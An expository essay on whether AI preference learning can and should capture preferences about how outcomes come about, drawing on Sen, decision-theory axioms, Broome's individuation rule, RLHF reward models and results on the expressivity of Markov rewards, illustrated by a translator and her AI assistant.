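# Should preference learning respect preferences over how good outcomes are brought about?

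## What it means to care how an outcome comes about

A process-dependent preference is a preference between two ways of reaching the same end result. People often care who made a decision, whether someone treated them fairly along the way, and whether they did the thing themselves. In preference learning, an AI system infers what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour. If it counts only end results, it will miss these preferences or treat them as errors.

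Suppose Ana has a text to translate. She can do it herself in three hours, or an AI assistant can do it in one. The finished text would be the same, word for word. Ana usually does it herself. She may be wasting two hours each time, as someone who considered only the text and the time would conclude. Or she may want to be the one who translates it, in which case the extra two hours give her what she wants.

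The economist Amartya Sen distinguished culmination outcomes from comprehensive outcomes. A culmination outcome is the end result alone, such as a finished translation. A comprehensive outcome is the end result together with the process that led to it, so "a translation that Ana made in three hours" and "a translation that the assistant made in one" are different comprehensive outcomes with the same culmination outcome. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued that preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who chooses.

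Economists who study well-being use a related term, procedural utility, for the well-being that people get from a process itself, apart from its results. *Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2003) contrasts the "what" with the "how". A person can have a process-dependent preference without getting much procedural utility. Ana, for example, might spend three miserable hours over a difficult text and still prefer to have done it herself.

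Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, observed in a series of posts about how machines might learn human values that people judge a situation partly by how they got into it, and that they resent it much more if someone forced or manipulated them into it than if they reached it by "natural" means. Armstrong added that people's ideas of acceptable manipulation change over time and are full of biases and false beliefs. So a machine designed to respect these judgements could not accept all of them as they are.

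### Who acts, how people are treated, and what is real

Ana's case is about who acts. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar fictional case. Maya lets an AI agent answer her landlord and rebook a flight, but hesitates when it offers to turn her notes into a full entry in her therapy journal. Part of what she would lose is "something that was supposed to be hers to do". Taking part in an activity can have value beyond what it produces.

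Making a decision is separable from carrying it out. A diner who would have ordered the fish anyway may still mind if her host orders it for her, even though the kitchen cooks it either way. Choosing something also differs from accepting it by default. An employee can get the same pension fund by ticking a box or, if that fund is the default, by leaving the form blank. *Process Utility and the Effect of Inaction Frames* uses the term *process utility* for what people gain from the way they obtain an outcome. The term covers this second difference too, because the paper treats action and inaction as two processes that can lead to the same outcome.

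Other process preferences concern how people are treated. Frey and colleagues give the example of university staff who agree completely with a decision but are unhappy because nobody properly consulted them about it. They wanted a say, even though it would not have changed the decision. These preferences can also concern the treatment of third parties. Ana might accept the assistant's translation but object on learning that it had pestered one of her colleagues for help with the idioms.

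People can also care whether a result is earned or whether it is real. Armstrong gives an example of the first in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. A person likes bacon and wants to stay slim. Liposuction, which the example assumes to be costless, would allow both, but the person might not want to be slim that way. An example of the second is a handwritten letter from a friend, which most readers value less once they learn that a program composed it, even though the words are the same.

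*Beyond outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2005) divides the sources of procedural utility a little differently, into how institutions make decisions, activities that people like or dislike in themselves, and how others treat them. Ana's pleasure in translating would belong with the activities. The list does not single out authenticity, which deserves its own place because it can depend on facts that nobody involved ever notices; the recipient of the letter, for example, may never learn who wrote it.

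These differences affect what a learning system would need to know. A simple log can record whether Ana or the assistant translated the text. It is harder to record whether a committee listened to its staff or consulted them only as a formality, because that depends on tone and intention. Whether a letter is genuine depends on its history, which the letter itself may not show. A person can also have several of these preferences at once. Ana may like doing the work and also feel that she can put her name only to a translation she made.

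### Ends, means and mistakes

Several different explanations could account for Ana's choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) draws one relevant distinction, between terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which a person wants as a means to something else. In the paper's example, an assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if Alice enjoys them more, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

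Process preferences divide in the same way. A preference for a process is non-instrumental if the person wants the process for itself, and instrumental if she wants it because it tends to give better results. Ana may translate by hand because she likes weighing one word against another. Or she may do it because the practice keeps her fluent, or because she will then know the text well when the client telephones with questions. Fluency and familiarity are also results, but they lie outside the finished text, so they can differ even when the text is the same.

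To test whether Ana's preference is instrumental, suppose she could gain the same fluency and familiarity some other way, without effort. Her preference is instrumental if she would then hand the text to the assistant, and at least partly non-instrumental if she would still want to translate it herself. In practice nobody can hold every other result fixed like this, and most people's reasons are probably mixed.

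Marklund and colleagues warn about systems that treat a means as an end. Process preferences can also lead to the reverse error, in which a system treats an end as a means. If its designers assume that every process is a means, the system will look for a quicker substitute. It might offer Ana a finished translation after one hour, along with twenty minutes of vocabulary drill. She should be delighted with that if she wanted the practice, but if she wanted to translate for its own sake, she has lost the thing she cared about.

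Neither kind of preference is a mistake in itself, but Ana could be making one. Perhaps she thinks the assistant writes stilted prose because the version she tried two years ago did. Her preference is then instrumental and rests on a false belief, and it should disappear once she compares the two texts. Or perhaps there is no belief behind it, and she has always translated by hand and never reconsidered. If on reflection she would much rather have the two hours, she has been losing an afternoon every few weeks to status quo bias, the tendency to favour the present state of affairs because it is the present one.

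Even if people value a process only for the pleasure it gives, a system that serves their preferences has to keep track of the process. Armstrong uses murder mysteries to show this in *Mysteries, identity, and preferences over non-rewards*. Most viewers would rather not know the killer's name at the start, although everyone knows it by the end. One can say that they want the enjoyment of finding out, and that the process is only a means to it. Armstrong rejects this reduction to pleasure for some of his own preferences, but his more useful point is that accepting it solves only part of the problem, because a system that maximised the viewers' enjoyment would still have to control what they know and when they know it.

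Ana may also have no settled preference. In the liposuction example, the person has not thought about the operation before. Armstrong imagines that this person would oppose it after hearing a description that begins with lazy people who cheat, but favour it after hearing one that begins with efficient people who optimise. Ana might similarly give different answers to an assistant that asked "Shall I save you two hours?" and one that asked "Would you like me to take this over from you?", and each assistant could then record its answer as what Ana had wanted all along.

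### How a machine learns what people want

Most of the mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *state* is a description of how things stand at one moment, such as "half the text is done and it is eleven o'clock". An *action* is something the person or program can do in a state, such as translating the next paragraph or handing over the file. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions by which something happened, so Ana's three hours are one trajectory and the assistant's single hour is another. A *reward function* assigns numbers to what happens, and the system tries to maximise their total.

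Nobody knows how to write that rule down for most of what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is far from clear what function of the robot's sensor readings would describe a well-scrambled one. The paper's method has people recognise good behaviour instead of specifying it. A person watches two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. One part of the system fits a reward function to these answers. Another part learns behaviour that scores highly on that function, and people compare clips of the new behaviour in the next round.

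A *reward model* is a reward function that a program learns in this way from human judgements, usually comparisons of two options. Comparisons are popular for a practical reason. People find it much easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give each a well-calibrated score, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out. The usual way to turn comparisons back into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each option has a hidden score $R$ and that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability

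$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

The model's prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, it predicts an even split. If $A$ scores one point more, it predicts that people will choose $A$ about 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's actual answers most probable. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, a clip's score is the sum of the rewards for each step.

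The prediction then depends on what the reward model scores. If it scores only finished texts, Ana's two options get the same score because they end in the same text. The model therefore predicts that she will choose each option half the time, and no amount of data about her can change that prediction. A reward model that scores whole trajectories can give the two options different scores, since their trajectories differ in almost every step.

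Developers mostly train language models with a descendant of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model usually takes in a prompt and a complete answer and returns a single number, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The raters of 2017 watched a simulated robot move, so they saw at least a little of how it did things, but a rater who compares two answers sees only the finished products. A rater shown Ana's request and the assistant's translation can't tell from them whether Ana would rather have done the work herself.

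*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from a record of what someone did, without raters, given an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward. The result depends heavily on that assumption. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for optimal behaviour, which would mean that Ana cannot be making a mistake and that her three hours must be the best use of her time by her own standards. A looser assumption, noisy-rational choice, is that people choose better options more often, with a set amount of random error; the formula above is one version of it. This allows for occasional mistakes, but a habit is not much like a random error, so someone who translates by hand nearly every time out of habit will still appear to want to.

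Two terms from this literature can mislead. A "process reward model", in Lambert's account, grades each step of a language model's written reasoning, typically by whether the step is correct. Developers may use one only to get more correct answers, and it has no particular connection with anyone's preference for one process over another. "Value" means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning, but a moral or ethical principle in discussions of what AI systems ought to do, and Lambert notes that papers on human feedback do not always distinguish the two. In the question of whether Ana's preference is a value or a bias, the word has its everyday sense of something she cares about.

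### Two questions

Can a learner represent process-dependent preferences, and detect them in the data it has? And if it detects one, should it act on it?

One answer does not imply another. A company might be convinced that Ana's wish to translate deserves respect and still have built a reward model that scores only texts and so cannot represent the wish. Or its system might predict her choices perfectly, including the occasional busy week when she hands the work over, and the company would still not know whether she values translating or is following a routine she would gladly drop.

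If the assistant mistakes one of Ana's values for a bias and starts translating unasked, she gets the right text in a way she did not want, but she can at least complain. If it mistakes a bias for a value, it does not step in, and she keeps losing two hours each time. The second error is harder to notice, because Ana keeps choosing as she always has and each choice looks like further evidence that the assistant understood her correctly.

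## Can the process be counted as part of the outcome?

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, ranks options by their outcomes. It seems easy to accommodate Ana's preference by adding "translated by Ana" to the description of the outcome. Her two options then have different outcomes, and she can prefer one to the other. Sen argued for this kind of approach. Its weakness is that it can make any behaviour look rational, including behaviour Ana herself would consider a waste of time.

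### The best chair

In Sen's example, a guest at a garden party sees the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host seated her in it, but she takes a less comfortable one if she has to choose for herself.

Someone who recorded only where she sat would conclude that she likes plain chairs, and might thoughtfully reserve one for her next time. Her ranking of comprehensive outcomes, which include who did the choosing, is different:

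$$\text{best chair, host's choice} \;\succ\; \text{plain chair, her choice} \;\succ\; \text{best chair, her choice}.$$

This is an ordinary ranking, and she chooses the highest-ranked option her situation allows. The ranking is the same whether she is protecting her reputation or thinks it greedy to take the best chair even when nobody is looking. Sen concluded that people with preferences about process can still be treated as maximisers, but that the regularities economists expect in people's choices need substantial changes.

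One of those regularities is the contraction property, under which a person who picks an option from a set should still pick it when some of the other options are removed. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss two more of Sen's examples, both of which violate it. A polite guest chooses from three slices of cake, $x$, $y$ and $z$, in increasing order of size. She never takes the largest, so she takes $y$. If the plate holds only $x$ and $y$, she takes $x$. No ranking based only on the slices' own features, such as size, can produce both choices, but a ranking that puts "the second-largest slice" above "the largest slice" can.

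In the other example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays away when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. From the second offer, she learns something about her host that bears on how the visit will go. Her choices break the contraction property, as the cake-eater's do, even if she doesn't care about process. A system that found this pattern in someone's choices would still have to work out whether the person cared about process or had learned something from the options.

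### One treat and two children

Fairness raises a harder problem because it involves chance. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a society might reasonably prefer a lottery between two people to favouring one of them. Another economist, Mark Machina, gave a family version of the case in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between Abigail having it and Benjamin having it, but she would rather flip a coin than give it to either outright.

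Expected utility theory assigns a number, a utility, to each outcome and ranks a gamble by the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The theory rests partly on the independence axiom. Write $\{pA, (1-p)C\}$ for a lottery that yields $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise, and $A \preceq B$ for "$B$ is at least as good as $A$". The axiom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry states it, is that if $A \preceq B$, then for any $C$ and any $p$

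$$\{pA, (1-p)C\} \preceq \{pB, (1-p)C\}.$$

In other words, a part that two lotteries share should make no difference to how they compare.

Now let $A$ be "Abigail gets the treat" and $B$ "Benjamin gets the treat", with nothing recorded about how.

1. The mother is indifferent between the two, so $A \preceq B$.
2. Take $C$ to be $B$ and $p$ to be one half. The axiom gives $\{\tfrac12 A, \tfrac12 B\} \preceq \{\tfrac12 B, \tfrac12 B\}$.
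3. The lottery on the right gives Benjamin the treat however the coin lands, so it is the same thing as $B$.
4. The coin flip is therefore no better than giving the treat to Benjamin. But the mother strictly prefers the flip, which contradicts the axiom.

The utilities give the same result more quickly. The flip is worth $\tfrac12 u(A) + \tfrac12 u(B)$, and an average cannot be larger than both of its numbers. Even if she slightly preferred one gift to the other, the flip would have to rank between them.

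Suppose instead that outcomes include how the child got the treat. Let $A_g$ and $B_g$ be the outcomes in which the mother gives it directly to Abigail or Benjamin, and $A_f$ and $B_f$ the outcomes in which the child wins it by a fair flip. Set $u(A_g) = u(B_g) = 0$ and $u(A_f) = u(B_f) = 1$. The flip now has an expected utility of 1, and giving the treat directly to either child has an expected utility of 0. The proof fails at its second step, because mixing $A_g$ with $B_g$ no longer produces $\{\tfrac12 A_f, \tfrac12 B_f\}$, the lottery the mother likes.

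The theorem behind expected utility assumes that a person can rank every lottery over the outcomes, but some of these lotteries make no sense once the process is part of the outcome. One offers $A_f$ for certain, so that Abigail wins a fair flip she could not have lost. Another uses a coin to decide which child receives the treat without a coin. Standard theory already allows some impossible options, such as the Stanford entry's example of an act that leads to a "miserable wet stroll" whether or not it rains. But in the mother's case, the impossible lotteries are the ones that would show how much of the flip's appeal lies in Abigail winning fairly and how much in Benjamin winning fairly. Real flips always offer the two together, so no choice she could actually make would separate them.

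### If any history can be an outcome

The mother might also care about the odds. She might think a 60–40 coin nearly as good as a fair one and a 99–1 coin a sham. The outcome then has to record the odds as well. Let $V(p)$ be any number at all that measures how much she likes a coin that gives Abigail a chance $p$, and give the outcomes "Abigail wins at odds $p$" and "Benjamin wins at odds $p$" the utility $V(p)$ each. The expected utility of the coin is

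$$pV(p) + (1-p)V(p) = V(p).$$

So every such pattern of preferences fits the theory. A mother who loved coins weighted 73–27 and hated coins weighted 74–26 would fit it as well as the mother who wants to be fair.

A simpler construction works for any behaviour. It takes a person's complete history, meaning everything she does and everything that happens to her, and assigns it a utility of 1 and every other possible history 0. Her behaviour has produced the only history with positive utility, so she has maximised her utility. If chance plays a part, the construction assigns 1 to every history in which each of her actions is the one she would take at that point, and 0 to the rest. Her way of behaving then has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible. This works for Ana whether she loves translating or does it from habit, and it would also work if she typed each paragraph, deleted it and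 typed it again.

The psychologist Amos Tversky stated this emptiness objection in 1975, in a passage that Baccelli and Mongin quote. He argued that without constraints on how one interprets the consequences, one can always make them satisfy the axioms, which leaves the theory empty both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for it. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had complained a few years earlier that after redescribing consequences to save the axioms, "no longer is zero the same as zero". He had in mind a well-known puzzle about gambles, in which a prize of nothing is relabelled as "nothing, with regret".

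Baccelli and Mongin also raise a logical objection that applies even when the new description is sensible. Once the outcomes are redescribed, the mother obeys the independence axiom only because it no longer covers her case. The axiom would be equally consistent with her hating coin flips. They would like a repaired principle to imply the surprising preference, given the person's other preferences, rather than merely allow it.

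One could accept all this. The Stanford entry describes a view on which expected utility theory sets no standard that anyone could fail to meet, and instead organises what we know about a person's beliefs and desires. This view is coherent, but it means the theory cannot help us decide whether Ana is making a mistake. The theory is also of little use for prediction. A utility function that gives 1 to exactly what Ana did last week implies nothing about next week, because that exact week will never recur. A learner free to use any such function could fit all its data perfectly without learning anything from them.

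The problem, though, comes from the lack of limits rather than from the process as such. Baccelli and Mongin show this, perhaps more clearly than they intend, when they adapt a model of choice under social norms by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura. The model describes the options simply as slices of cake and adds a rule that forbids some of them, here the largest on the plate. A revised contraction property then applies only to the slices that the rule permits. Baccelli and Mongin judge that this rescues the property "only trivially" in the original example, because the guest switches from $y$ to $x$ when $y$ has become the largest slice and is therefore forbidden. But if the plate also holds a fourth slice, $w$, smaller than the rest, the property does rule out some behaviour. A guest who takes $y$ from all four slices must still take it after someone else eats $w$, because $z$ is still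 the largest and $y$ is still allowed. With the rule fixed in advance, switching to $x$ would be inconsistent.

### Hammond's decision trees

Peter Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) tries to derive the independence axiom from principles that look harder to reject. It treats a decision problem as a tree in which a person chooses at some forks and chance determines the branch at others. Hammond's consequentialism requires that only consequences matter, and that what a person does at a fork depends only on the part of the tree still ahead of her. She must also do at each fork what she planned to do there.

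A small decision tree shows how independence follows. With probability $1-p$, the person gets $C$ and has no choice to make. With probability $p$, she chooses between $A$ and $B$. By then she can no longer get $C$, so she should ignore it, and if she thinks $B$ at least as good as $A$, she should be content to take $B$. Since her plans have to match her actions, she should also think the plan $\{pB, (1-p)C\}$ at least as good as $\{pA, (1-p)C\}$, as the independence axiom requires.

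The mother tells the children that Abigail gets the treat if the coin lands heads, and it lands heads. If only the future matters, and only who gets the treat, she is now indifferent between the children and may as well give it to Benjamin. In Machina's version, the losing child has a stronger argument. Their mother prefers flipping a coin to simply giving the treat away, so she ought to flip again before she gives it to the winner. The same argument would apply after every flip, so she would never give the treat away. The mother answers that the child has already had a chance.

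Hammond would count anything that ought to affect a decision as part of the consequences, so "Benjamin gets the treat that Abigail won" is a worse consequence than "Abigail gets the treat she won". Machina leaves such history out of the consequences, but denies that a rational person must ignore the past. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences*, quote Machina's view that Hammond's consequentialism is essentially separability extended over time. Separability here means that one can value what happens on one branch without looking at the others, which people who reject the independence axiom already deny.

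Both accounts fit the mother's behaviour, so watching her cannot settle which is right. Hammond's reply also weakens his argument, which loses its force once the consequences include enough detail. If they leave out how the treat was awarded, the mother can meet the argument's requirements only by disregarding the very thing she cares about. She does meet them once that detail is included, but so does a mother who keeps flipping until she gets bored, provided that "won on the flip at which mother got bored" is a consequence too. Hammond also needs people to have settled behaviour in every decision tree that one can assemble from the consequences, including trees that award a treat "won by a fair flip" where nobody has flipped anything.

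### Keeping process and result apart

Another option is to list the process and the result as separate items and ask how people combine them. In *Valuing Processes*, Sandbu (2007) built on Sen to extend the formal theory of preference in this way. Sandbu found that people who care about processes would still satisfy the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference if certain separability conditions hold. Roughly, this axiom rules out choosing $x$ over $y$ on one occasion and $y$ over $x$ on another when both are available each time.

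Conditions of this kind limit how far the value of one item can depend on the other. A strong version would require that if Ana prefers to translate poems herself, she also prefers to translate contracts herself. This gives the theory some content, since Ana's preferences could violate it. But real people may well violate it for good reasons. Ana might want to translate the poems herself and be glad to hand off the contracts. Similarly, the mother who flips a coin to decide which child gets a treat would be very wrong to flip one for medicine that only Benjamin needed.

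Sandbu also considers why people value processes. The example of Ana's fluency followed the usual distinction between valuing something as a means and valuing it for itself. Sandbu adds *dependent non-instrumental* value. A process has this kind of value if it matters only because it does a certain job, but its value comes from something other than the job. Sandbu explains this by what the process symbolises about the outcome or gives evidence of.

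The mother's coin seems to fit. If she flipped it and then gave the treat to Benjamin regardless, the flip would be worthless, so its value depends on its deciding who gets the treat. But the flip matters because it treats the children as equals, not because it picks a better recipient. Ana may be similar. Suppose she would lose all interest in translating a text if the client were going to throw her version away and print the assistant's. She might still care about being the translator of something that people read, and not only about the printed text. If so, a system that gave her translation work nobody would read would preserve the activity but remove what made it worth doing.

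### Broome's rule

None of this settles which features of a process may count as part of an outcome. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, responding to Baccelli and Mongin, would keep the expected utility rule and constrain the utility function, but someone then has to choose the constraints. The philosopher John Broome proposed one in *Weighing Goods* (1991), that two outcomes are distinct if some difference between them "makes it rational to have a preference", and otherwise are the same.

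Broome's example is a man called Maurice, whose case Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out in detail. Offered home or Rome, Maurice stays at home. Offered Rome or a mountaineering trip, he goes to Rome. Offered mountaineering or home, he goes mountaineering. His preferences run in a circle, and transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ also prefers $A$ to $C$, forbids circles. Maurice protests that staying at home is cowardly if the alternative is a mountain, and not if it is Rome. If there are really two ways of staying at home, his ranking is a straight line:

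$$\text{home, not Rome} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountains} \succ \text{home, not mountains}.$$

Under Broome's rule, Maurice may make this split only if avoiding cowardice, or the appearance of it, is a good enough reason to care which trip he turned down. Broome also considered a variant that lets people split outcomes however they like but still requires them to be indifferent between the resulting outcomes unless there is a reason to prefer one.

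Under this rule, the mother is consistent if a fair chance is a reason to prefer $A_f$ to $A_g$, because they are then two outcomes. Otherwise they are one outcome, and the four-step proof shows that she is inconsistent. Her choices can't settle the question, since they are the same either way. The independence axiom can't settle it either, because one has to know what the outcomes are before applying it. Most people would let her distinguish outcomes by fairness but wouldn't let a mother who insisted on pennies minted in even years distinguish them by date, because they think fairness matters and dates on pennies don't.

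In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) used the argument against a moderate view descended from David Hume, on which combinations of preferences can be irrational but no single preference can. Broome claims that this view is unstable. If any preference is acceptable on its own, people can split outcomes without limit, and no combination is ever inconsistent. If some splits are ruled out, then some preferences are unreasonable in themselves, which the Humean denies.

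The philosopher James Dreier wanted a solution that would not require outsiders to judge anybody's reasons, and suggested asking Maurice whether he cares which alternative he is turning down. If he does, the split is legitimate; if he had failed to notice the circle, his preferences are irrational. Dreier tests this by whether Maurice would rank staying at home, having turned down Rome, above mountaineering. Mamou objects that this comparison can give the wrong answer. Mamou invents Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because she becomes homesick in Rome if she knows that she could have stayed at home. Her choices make sense too, but nothing in her story implies that she would pass the test, because the special relation in her case is between home and Rome.

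Baccelli and Mongin also think the best available rule is to treat outcomes as different when the person actually has a preference between them, but they point out that this is hard to apply. One can ask a guest about politeness and cake, but people may have no idea how they divide up the outcomes of a complicated gamble. Preference learning adds a further difficulty, because the system would have to know whether Ana cares who translates before it could decide whether to include that in the description of her options.

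A more serious problem is that the rule also lets in status quo bias. If Ana has drifted into preferring whatever she did last time, that is an actual preference, so "the same as last time" becomes a legitimate feature of the outcome. Broome's rule could exclude it, but only if "rational" means more than consistent with Ana's other attitudes. Baccelli and Mongin note that the word has a thin sense, which covers any choice that fits the person's own aims, and a thick sense, in which the aims need justifying too. Broome's rule excludes very little if "rational" is meant in the thin sense. Using the thick sense requires deciding whether having always done something is ever a good reason to do it, and that takes a test of reasonableness from outside decision theory.

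Developers make this kind of judgement whenever they choose what a reward model can take into account, even if they think of it as engineering. A model might take into account who did the work but not how it was done last time. If its rewards can reflect history at all, it can learn that Ana wants to be the translator. But it cannot represent a wish to carry on as before, so it will attribute her loyalty to an old routine to random error or a love of translating.

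## What reward functions can and cannot express

Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. These rewards can express some preferences over how an outcome is brought about. For example, the current action includes who translates a paragraph, so a Markov reward can give one point for each paragraph Ana translates and none for each paragraph the assistant translates. The total reward is then higher when Ana spends three hours on the translation than when the assistant spends one, although the texts are identical.

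A reward function based on the current state and action cannot express a preference that depends on earlier events unless the state records them. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should be rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state omits the request, the robot must get the same reward whether or not the coffee was wanted.

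### Three ways to describe a task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which wishes a designer can convey to a learner through a Markov reward. They work with *policies*, which are rules that fix an action for every state. A policy's score is the expected total reward from the starting state, usually with later rewards counting for less.

The designer can describe what she wants in three ways. She can list the acceptable policies, which should then all get the same score, higher than any other policy's. She can rank policies, leaving pairs unranked where she has no view. Or she can rank trajectories, which lets her specify how the learner should reach a goal as well as which goal to reach. Sen's comprehensive outcomes are close to trajectories, so a ranking of trajectories is the closest of the three to a process-dependent preference.

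The main theorem is that each kind of task has instances that no Markov reward function can express. It does not show that most tasks are inexpressible. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that if the task is a single policy with a fixed action in each state, some Markov reward always makes it optimal. A Markov reward can therefore always make "Ana translates everything" optimal. The difficulty arises when a reward has to make several policies equally good and better than the rest, or match a whole ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate think the ranking matters in practice because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to order the imperfect ones correctly.

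### Always move in the same direction

One of the inexpressible tasks is simple. A walker moves around a grid, and the state is its position. The task is to move in the same direction at every step, so the acceptable policies are "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down".

Suppose that the walker might start in any cell, and that some Markov reward makes all four policies optimal.

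1. "Always right" is optimal, so moving right is a best move in every cell.
2. The same argument applies to the other three policies, so in every cell all four moves are best moves.
3. A policy that makes only best moves is itself optimal.
4. Every policy is therefore optimal, including one that turns at every other cell.

The reward cannot penalise turning, because a turn is a relation between two moves and the reward depends on only one of them.

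If the walker always starts in the same cell, its position can reveal part of its past. A walker that moves up from the cell to the right of the start must have turned, and a Markov reward can penalise that move. So whether a reward can reflect history depends partly on whether the state contains information about it. The task still fails the strict test of Abel and colleagues, because "always right" gets the same score as a policy that goes right along the starting row but would go up in cells it never enters.

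### Exactly one of two letters

Their other main example has two states and two actions, and the task is to take each action in exactly one state. Suppose Ana has a letter to translate every Monday and another every Thursday. She wants to translate one each week and leave the other to the assistant, and she doesn't mind which. The state records only which letter is on her desk.

Write 1 for "Ana translates" and 2 for "the assistant translates", and let $V_{12}$ be the score of the policy in which Ana does Mondays and the assistant does Thursdays. Who translates a letter makes no difference to which letter comes next, so all four policies pass through the same states equally often. Let $w_M$ and $w_T$ be the number of Mondays and Thursdays, with later ones counting for less. Then

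$$V_{ij} = w_M R(M,i) + w_T R(T,j),$$

and it follows that

$$V_{11} + V_{22} = V_{12} + V_{21},$$

because each side contains the same four terms. If $V_{12}$ and $V_{21}$ both equal the highest possible score, the right-hand side is twice that score. The left-hand side can match it only if $V_{11}$ and $V_{22}$ are also as high as possible. Any Markov reward that makes both ways of sharing the letters optimal therefore also makes it optimal for Ana to do both letters, or for the assistant to.

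Giving the two sharing policies different scores does not help. If $V_{12} > V_{11}$ and $V_{21} > V_{22}$, the right-hand side is larger than the left, which contradicts the equation.

A designer could settle for a reward that favours Ana translating on Mondays and the assistant translating on Thursdays. In a normal week, they would share the work, as Ana wants. But if she were away one Monday, the assistant would translate both that day's letter and Thursday's, because the reward depends on the day rather than on whether the work is shared.

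*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) handles the two-state case with two rewards and a minimum total for each. In the letters example, each letter the assistant translates earns $1$ on the first reward and $-1$ on the second, and the totals must be at least $2$ and $-8$. The assistant's discounted count of letters must therefore lie between 2 and 8. If each letter counts for 90% as much as the one before, this count is about 4.7 or 5.3 under the two sharing policies, 0 if Ana translates everything and 10 if the assistant does, so only the sharing policies meet both minimums.

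Unfortunately, so does an assistant that flips a coin for every letter. Its expected count is 5, although in half the weeks the same party translates both letters. No other choice of rewards and minimums would exclude it, because its expected total on any scale is the average of the totals for the two sharing policies.

### An algorithm for finding out

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. For each policy, it computes how often the learner can expect to take each action in each state. The policy's score is then the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these frequencies, as in the equation for Ana's letters. Acceptable policies must tie, which gives a set of equations, and must beat the others by some margin, which gives a set of inequalities. Linear programming, a standard method, then finds the rewards that maximize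 the margin. If the largest possible margin is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task.

The algorithm needs to check just the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, so its computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This relies on rewards being able to take any numerical value. If they must come from a fixed finite list, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

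The researchers ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Failures therefore also occur outside specially constructed cases, but people's preferences aren't random, so we can't infer much about how often a real preference would fail. The algorithm also needs a full description of the environment and a complete list of acceptable policies. A designer who has both can use it to discover that her definition of the state leaves something out, but a preference learner can't supply the list because it is still learning which policies are acceptable.

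### Adding the missing history

The usual fix is to add the missing history to the state. For Ana's letters, one bit is enough to split the Thursday state into "Thursday, and Ana did Monday's letter" and "Thursday, and the assistant did Monday's letter". A Markov reward can then give a point on Thursday if whoever didn't do Monday's letter does this one.

History can also affect what is possible. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can get from a corridor into a certain room only if it has already visited the room with the key. Entering earns a reward, so the same move from the corridor is sometimes rewarded and sometimes not. The reward is for being in the room and only the door depends on history, but the reward can seem to depend on history too unless the state includes one extra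 bit recording whether the agent has the key. A system could misread Ana in the same way. If Monday's letter makes Thursday's easier, her choice on Thursday may depend on who did Monday's even though she doesn't care about taking turns.

Designers often organise this kind of memory as a *reward machine*, a small flowchart that moves from one box to another when certain events happen and gives rewards for those moves. Ana's would need three boxes, for "Monday's letter is still to do", "Ana did it" and "the assistant did it". *RM-VLM* (2026) explains that a reward that depends on history when only the environment's state is considered becomes Markov when the current box is considered too.

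A larger problem is the number of states. Each remembered yes-or-no fact can double it, so ten of them can multiply it by 1,024. Remembering everything is much worse, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on general histories are a reasonable target for learning. The emptiness objection is also a practical problem here, and a learner can avoid it only by assuming that some details of the past don't matter.

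A good summary of the history can take far less memory than the full record. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) studies fairness over time and opens with two plans for delivering 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. The other sends each country 10,000 a month for four months. Each country gets 40,000 doses under both plans, but the second seems fairer, especially if early doses prevent more illness. Judging a plan month by month requires the running totals but not the order of every shipment. In another of the paper's examples, three children share 24 doughnuts. There are about 282 billion orders in which to hand them out, but only 325 possible final tallies.

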